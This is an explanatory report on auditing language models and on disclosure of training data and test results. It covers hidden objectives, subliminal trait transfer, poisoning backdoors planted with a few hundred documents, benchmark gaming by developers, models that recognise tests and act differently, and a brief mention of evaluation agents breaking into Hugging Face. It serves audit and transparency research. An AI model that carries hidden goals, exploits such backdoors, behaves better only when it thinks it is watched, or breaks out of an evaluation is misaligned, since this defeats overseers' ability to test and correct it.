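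In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool and no training data identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other ways of inspecting the model's internals. The tool's descriptions sometimes mentioned known reward-model biases at the moment the model put chocolate in a recipe. So the information was inside the model, and an auditor could occasionally extract it without seeing the training documents, but only with white-box access. These rates cannot be compared with the earlier 13%, because the later agents used a newer model and different software.

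*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for agents that had training data. Those with only the pre-training sample often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the new tool gave them no advantage. Agents that also had the fine-tuning data did worse. They seemed to assume the fault came from fine-tuning, so they searched mainly in that data and overlooked the documents.

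More disclosure therefore made the audit less successful, at least for these agents. A person might have searched more widely, but a real auditor would have far more data to search and would also have to guess where to start. A record of which datasets the developer used at each stage, and why, could help the auditor decide, though none of these experiments tested that.

Auditors' tools are still changing quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes versions of the autoencoder that combine information from several parts of a model and make fewer false claims. It also reports that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

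### Using the data to explain a real fault

All these faults were planted, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe one that arose by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language, which any user could have noticed. The written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, often long before it began to answer, even though little in the question justified this.

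The researchers suspected that some examples in the fine-tuning data mistakenly paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They looked in the data and found such examples.

An outsider with white-box access might have formed the same suspicion, but only someone with the training data could have confirmed it. A regulator would need that confirmation to order the faulty examples removed, as with the medical chatbot's outdated reference book.

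Access to the training data helped auditors most in tracing a cause and connecting behaviours that otherwise looked unrelated. It mattered less for noticing that something was wrong, which auditors often did from behaviour alone. Its value also depends on whether a reader can recognise the cause in the data, and one model can pass some traits to another through text that looks harmless.

These experiments also did not test how much training data helps outside auditors. In the 2025 game, everyone who searched the data worked for Anthropic, and the only outside team did not have the data. None of the later experiments compared outsiders who had the data with outsiders who did not. Such a comparison is now possible because Sheshadri and colleagues published both their Llama model and the data they used to give it the hidden objective.

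## Faults that the data does not show: subliminal learning and poisoned documents

The planted documents in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game described the cause of the fault in plain English. Two kinds of experiment suggest that auditors can't count on finding such a description in the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to the trait. In data poisoning, someone plants documents that a reader might well find suspicious, but so few that a reader is unlikely to come across one.

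### How a trait passes through unrelated text

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice, known as distillation, is a cheap way to pass on skills. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that the student can also acquire traits never mentioned in the text, which they called subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press notice on the study, students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

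Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked this copy to name its favourite animal. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction.

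The students often came to share the teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to skills and conditional behaviours. The table shows one result from van der Weijden and colleagues, followed by three from *Beyond Owls*.

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
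|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Donald Trump | Number sequences | Named him in about 78% of answers | About 0.06% for the control student |
| Counting letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% for men's names |
| Cheating at chess against a computer | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

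In the French and chess experiments, the students learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each point in its text. The text shows only the tokens the teacher chose, so an outsider who obtained just the text would be missing part of the training data.

### Why the models need a shared starting point

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. For example, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation rests on a theorem, which *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarises. Suppose fine-tuning has slightly changed the teacher's weights and the student still has the original ones. A small training step on any of the teacher's outputs will then move the student's weights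 towards the teacher's or sideways, but not away from them. The same weights serve many purposes, so a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers may also come to resemble it in other ways.

A toy experiment illustrates this. A small network learns to recognise digits using ten of its outputs, while its training ignores a few spare ones. A second network with the same random starting weights learns only to match the first network's spare outputs on images of random noise. It can then recognise digits far better than chance, though it has never trained on a picture of one.

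The theorem does not establish how far the student will move. Nor does it directly cover a teacher that has only a system prompt, since its weights are the same as the student's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt works largely by pushing the teacher's activations in one direction, and that training on the resulting numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled this push while the teacher was generating the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. A different base model represents the same idea in a different direction, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on it.

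### Disputes about the strength of the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA. This form of fine-tuning saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The researchers found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight in the model.

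In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the first of these findings to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but small add-ons need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, the smallest add-on worked best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with that add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. This is good evidence that subliminal learning does not depend on LoRA, though full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it.

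These results do not answer Nief and colleagues' second objection, which concerns the prompt. In one of their experiments, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the prompt used in training, so their results do not show how well the preference would persist under a different one. A preference that depends on the prompt may be hard for auditors to find, since AuditBench's agent often missed behaviours that depended on the context.

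The effect also varies widely between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some of their Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a system prompt passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, the view that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that some complex traits can transfer, but their students never matched the teacher, and small changes in the set-up greatly affected the results. In all these experiments the student's training data came entirely from the biased teacher, whereas a developer would usually mix text from many sources.

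### What someone reading the data would see

Van der Weijden and colleagues compared numbers from a teacher model with a preference for pandas with those from an ordinary one. Both favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, to about the same degree. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of sequence apart scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Given one sequence of each kind, it would correctly identify the panda teacher's 53% of the time. A better classifier might score higher, but a person reading the lists would have no reason to think of pandas.

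Ordinary prose may reveal more about the teacher's traits. Feng and colleagues discuss a related experiment in which the teacher answered everyday questions and a filter removed every answer that seemed to reveal its preference. This preference did pass between different base models, and later work found that people and AI judges could often identify it by reading the answers. So when a trait passes between different base models, the text may contain clues to it that the filter missed.

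Removing the obvious words is not a reliable defence either. Madl excluded the name of a company or other commercial entity from what the student model learned to predict, yet the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. In another experiment, the student developed a tendency to agree with false statements, and four kinds of audit failed to detect the transfer. Madl concludes that the best safeguard against such behaviours is controlling where the training data comes from, since checks on the finished model may find nothing.

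The case for recording provenance is strongest when investigators need to trace a fault to its source. Someone who asked Qwen about politicians would soon notice that it kept naming Trump, but could read all 10,000 number sequences without learning why. If a record showed which model had written them, the investigator could ask that model, the teacher, the same question. Access to the teacher may also make the data easier to check. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) pushed teachers' activations in a known direction and found that the changes the data would make to a model's weights correlated with that direction. This may lead to a useful audit, but the auditor would need to know which teacher to examine and have white-box access to it.

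### A near-constant number of planted documents

Poisoned data is a different problem because the planted text is visible in the data. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because the attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a fixed number of planted documents would be enough to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters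 (roughly, weights), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally the rest of the time.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

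In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests, and increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Clean data can still weaken a backdoor, even if the number of poisoned documents needed to plant one is near-constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples weakened a backdoor planted with 500 examples, but one planted with 1,500 held up even among 400,000 clean examples. The near-constant finding also concerns hidden triggers and may not apply to other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, studies how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality, and analyses that harm in terms of the share of the data that is corrupted.

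The largest gap in the 2025 study is that it did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive fine-tuning. Later results differ. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted simple preferences and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% at 65 million parameters but less than 15% at 1.3 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a triggered behaviour survived clean fine-tuning, and more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. A trigger may protect a behaviour because ordinary fine-tuning examples never set it off, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds at larger scales or for more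 harmful behaviours.

### Why a summary would miss them

The 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 260 billion tokens. A developer summarizing the main sources by size would have no reason to mention 420,000 of them. Under the European Union's template, developers are asked to list the largest web domains they scraped, so a small site would be left out. If the planted pages were on a very large site, the summary would include the site's name but no information about those pages.

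Random samples would do little better. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, about one in a million would be planted, and a sample of 10,000 would have roughly a 1% chance of containing even one. Ordinary tests of the model would probably miss the backdoor too, because they would be unlikely to include the trigger.

Having an AI system read all the data is more promising. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), an AI system flagged planted examples in the fine-tuning data of models in which black-box checks had found almost nothing. But planted examples made up at least 3% of that data, about 20,000 times their share of the training data for the largest models in the 2025 study. At that lower share, a system that wrongly flagged only one ordinary document in 10,000 would produce about 26,000 false alarms in a search for 250 planted documents.

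### What kind of record would help

For subliminal learning, a useful record would include the teacher model's name, version, system prompt and any fine-tuning, and whether the student came from the same base model. The name alone would not have distinguished the biased teacher from the control in many of these experiments, because they were the same model and only the system prompt differed. The European template requires less detail about synthetic data.

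Access to the data would still be useful even if nobody could spot the fault by reading it. An investigator with the suspect text and the base model could fine-tune one copy on that text and another on comparable text from an ordinary teacher, then compare how they behave. The researchers used the same method to show that the effect exists. Feng and colleagues warn that the same data can pass on a trait under some training settings and hardly at all under others, so the investigator would also need to know the developer's settings. A test under different settings could miss a trait that the developer's model had picked up.

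To trace planted documents, an outside investigator needs a complete, searchable copy of the data and a record of where and when the developer collected each document. Suppose a user finds a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. The investigator could search for the phrase to find the documents responsible, then use the record to find others from the same source that don't contain it. Membership access might be enough to confirm a suspicion that planted documents caused the fault if it accepted short phrases, but not if the investigator had to submit a whole document they had never seen.

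Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. Only someone who can search the data has this advantage, and a developer that deletes its copy after training loses it.

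## Test results that outsiders could not interpret: Llama 4 and FrontierMath

When the training data does not reveal the cause of a fault, regulators and customers rely more on tests of the model. A test score can mislead them even if the developer reports it accurately. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for a version of its Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released. A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced a record score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The public learned about a month later that the company owned most of the problems and had their solutions.

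### The version that users voted for

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method scores each model from the votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417, in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed it was the model Meta had released, but they soon noticed that the released model lacked the lively, emoji-filled style that voters had favored.

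LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked around 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below several models that were already months old.

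Meta had called the version experimental, so its announcement was literally true. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

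Outsiders corrected this score within days. Meta had released the model's weights, so anyone could compare the model's answers with the published ones, and LMArena could add the released version to its own leaderboard without anyone's permission. A regulator reading a developer's safety results may have neither advantage, since the developer often runs the tests itself and may have tested a version that outsiders cannot use.

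### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard over three months before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in the same period. Developers could see each version's score and did not have to publish the scores of those they rejected. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on the leaderboard.

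Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and their measured scores scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value, so the top-scoring version will look about 20 points better than it is. The expected gain is about 6 points with two versions and about 15 with ten.

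Cohere tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of its models. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, they imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, as in the example above.

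LMArena's other objections are stronger. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, but their figures for the gain are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would make the gain from 27 tests about 10 points. It also says this advantage fades as new votes come in after release.

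*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, also distinguishes real gains from lucky ones. Versions of a model may really differ in quality, and a benchmark is meant to help a developer find the best one, so only the part of the resulting gain in score that comes from luck is misleading.

This defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested. New votes would have corrected a lucky score for Maverick, but the experimental version's score would still not have applied to the released model. The drop from second place to about 32nd was also probably far too large to be luck.

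The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no academic laboratory testing private versions. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many versions as its capacity allows. Even if LMArena is right, leaderboard readers could not see how many versions a developer had tested to get a score.

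Singh and colleagues proposed that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal but changed its rules. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The leaderboard is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a developer that wants a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers can still test many versions privately, and only they see the results of the ones they drop.

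### A benchmark that one competitor owned

FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Leading models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Its contract required Epoch to get permission before revealing this, and Epoch received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then disclosed the funding in its paper but did not explain what OpenAI could see. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

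Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of nearly all of them. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could have checked it on a completed held-out set.

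Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development at all. No evidence contradicts this, but outsiders had no way to confirm it. A developer could also benefit from having the answers without training on them, by trying several versions or settings and keeping the one that scored best on the problems, much as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

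The testing conditions were another problem. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's score may have differed because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computation per question, or an older set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch used. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could not tell which explanation was right. Both scores could be correct, but a customer deciding whether to use o3 would have needed to know which better reflected the product on sale.

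Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. The benchmark's web page now discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems.

The held-out problems have since provided a way to check for cheating. When GPT-5 Pro was tested on the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and about 11% of the others, the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result is better evidence than a verbal promise.

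### How contamination changes a score

On a contaminated benchmark, a model's score mixes two abilities: answering new questions and answering questions it has already seen. Let c be the share of questions it has seen, p its score on unseen questions, and q its score on seen ones. Then:

observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose a model has already seen 20% of the questions on a test. It answers 95% of those correctly and 50% of the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59, or 59%. An outsider cannot tell this score from that of a model that had seen none of the questions and answered 59% correctly. A regulator that required a score of at least 55% would approve the first model, even though it can answer only 50% of new questions.

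A much weaker model could also score 59%. If it had seen 40% of the questions and again got 95% of them right, it would need to get only 35% of the others right. Outsiders cannot calculate a model's accuracy on unseen questions from the published score alone, because they also need to know what share of the questions it had seen and how many of those it got right.

With membership access, an outsider could score the model separately on questions it had seen in training and questions it had not. Without it, the outsider can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls, but this takes a lot of questions. If a model answers half of 50 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 9-point drop could easily be chance. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points.

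A developer can also raise a score by training on questions that merely resemble those in the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of similar prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, new questions in the same style would not expose the problem, because the training would have raised the model's score on those too.

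### Why OpenAI abandoned a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, and developers began reporting scores on it with most major releases. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised others to stop too.

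OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly, which would put the highest fair score at around 84%, when the leading models had already reached 80.9%.

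The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

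OpenAI could therefore detect contamination in its competitors' models without seeing their training data. But it could not work out how much the contamination had raised their scores, because a model may have seen a solution that it cannot recite, and a model that does recite a solution might have solved the problem without having seen it.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so readers could not assume that the errors had pushed every score in the same direction.

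Developers now sometimes write new tests to avoid contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test for the model of the same name, released in September 2026. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. This matters most for safety tests, where a good result is supposed to show how the model will behave in ordinary use. Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 was less likely to act deceptively in samples where it showed awareness of being evaluated. This is a correlation, so awareness may not have caused all of the difference.

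Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a measurement, based on the model's activations, that found unspoken awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, also reproduces the figures for individual turns. The activations suggested awareness in 6.8% of turns, while the model mentioned it in 1.1%. The two overlapped in only 0.3% of turns, so someone with black-box access would have missed nearly all the cases found in the activations.

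Anthropic judged that the low rate, together with its other evidence, gave it a reasonably full understanding of the model's behaviour. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations can largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

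Sometimes a model's awareness that it is being tested makes a result unusable. In 2025 Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests presented extreme situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and the model often said it recognised them as tests. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says it does not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation. A reader who saw only a low rate of blackmail would have had no reason to doubt it.

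### Can a test be open and still work?

Publishing a test can make it less useful. SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions were on the public web and ended up in models' training data, and OpenAI now favours privately written questions. Publication may also weaken safety tests, since a model that has read descriptions of a test may recognise it more easily.

A test report does not have to include the questions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes the instructions given to the model, the limits on computation, the code that runs the test and twelve sample problems, but keeps the other problems private. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives enough detail for readers to see how Epoch obtained a score, although they cannot repeat the whole test.

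In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy had left outsiders little chance of finding those errors themselves, whereas anyone could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about evaluators that hide some or all of their methods, warns that models can also become too closely fitted to the kinds of question popular on these evaluators' leaderboards. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could check private questions for errors, and the evaluator could publish the questions once it retires the test.

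A held-out test protects against contamination only if the developer being tested cannot see it. FrontierMath's questions were hidden from the public, but the developer with the most to gain from a high score had most of the answers.

### What a test report has to state

Some laws now require developers to publish test results, but a score is of little use to someone who does not know how the developer obtained it. These cases suggest that a report should contain at least the following.

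| The report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, and whether it is the one released | Users took the experimental Maverick's ranking for that of the public model |
| How many versions and attempts the developer tried, and how it chose the result | The best of 27 equally good versions looks better than it is |
| The instructions, tools, internet access and computation allowed | OpenAI and Epoch got very different results for o3 |
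| The number of questions, the grading method and the margin of error | Faulty tests rejected correct code, and small differences in score looked meaningful |
| Who paid for, wrote and ran the test, and who could see the questions and answers | Readers did not know that OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions |
| How the developer looked for contamination, with separate scores for held-out questions | A score of 59% may conceal an ability of 50% |
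| How often the model seemed to recognise the test, and how the developer measured this | Good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use |
| Any later corrections | Readers may rely on a result that the developer has withdrawn |

How a test environment is set up can affect safety as well as the score. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company then introduced stricter controls on its evaluations.

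Recent system cards already provide some of this information. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share weights but have different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states which of the two each test used. The results come from the final version unless the card notes otherwise. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated list of changes, including corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had set up wrongly. OpenAI also added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account.

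Outsiders can check some of these statements by testing the released model, as LMArena did with Maverick. But they can't learn from the model how many versions the developer rejected, or whether staff looked at the answers before choosing a version. That information is in the company's records, so someone independent has to be able to inspect them.

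## The European Union's public summary of training data

Under the European Union's AI Act, the public gets a summary of the data a developer used to train a general-purpose AI model, while the AI Office gets test results and a fuller description of the data. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to order changes to the models and fine their developers.

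Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that give their models away, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a form from the AI Office. For models released from 2 August 2025 onward, the summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for earlier models. If developers train a model further, they must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

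The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and explains its purposes. The Commission mainly wanted to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data is in a model, exercise their rights. It also hoped that companies building products on a model could judge how varied its data was, and that researchers could study its risks. Correcting faulty models is not a stated purpose, although the last two are close to it.

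### What a developer has to fill in

The form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, including any earlier model it modified. It ticks the kinds of data it used (text, images, audio, video) and one of three size ranges for each. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It also describes the languages in the data and gives the date it last collected any.

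The second part, on sources, is the longest.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed works | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which kinds of data | The rightsholders and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known, and a general description of the others | Names that are not already public |
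| Scraped websites | The crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and how they behave, the dates, the types of site, and the largest domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | The prompts and the text |
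| Other sources, such as human ratings | A description in words | The ratings and the raters' instructions |

In the third part, the developer explains how it respected the wishes of copyright holders who had opted out of data mining. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse.

Two thresholds determine much of what a reader can learn from the summary. The developer has to name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text, that the developer used. A developer that used forty public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up only 2.5%. For scraped websites, the developer ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. If it scraped two million domains, it would have to list 200,000.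 Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The domain list covers only sites scraped by the developer or on its behalf. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The archive counts as a public dataset, so a developer can name it without listing any of the sites in it.

### How much detail is enough?

The European Commission bases this level of detail partly on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that introduce an EU law, which describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission concluded that a list of every work would go beyond a summary. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers do not have to publish the exact mix of their sources or how they selected and cleaned the data. The form requires little about licensed works because their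 owners already know about the licences they signed. Copyright holders who need more detail can use other legal remedies, including existing EU rules on obtaining information in infringement cases.

For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. This would be a coarse kind of membership access, for whole sites instead of individual documents. But answering is voluntary, and only people with a legitimate interest could ask.

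Critics reply that the Act allowed a more demanding form. CSPLA (2024), which advises the French culture ministry on copyright, argued in December 2024 that the Act did not rule out listing the protected content that developers had used. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed a form requiring precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. The group's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the Commission adopted the proposed categories of data but replaced the precise figures with broad ranges.

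The form's ranges for training data size are now too broad to separate small models from the largest. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 models and found six in the top range for text and none in the bottom one. SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, was in the same range as xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The form also has no field for the share of data that came from each source, so a developer that licensed one small archive would tick the same box as one that trained almost entirely on licensed works.

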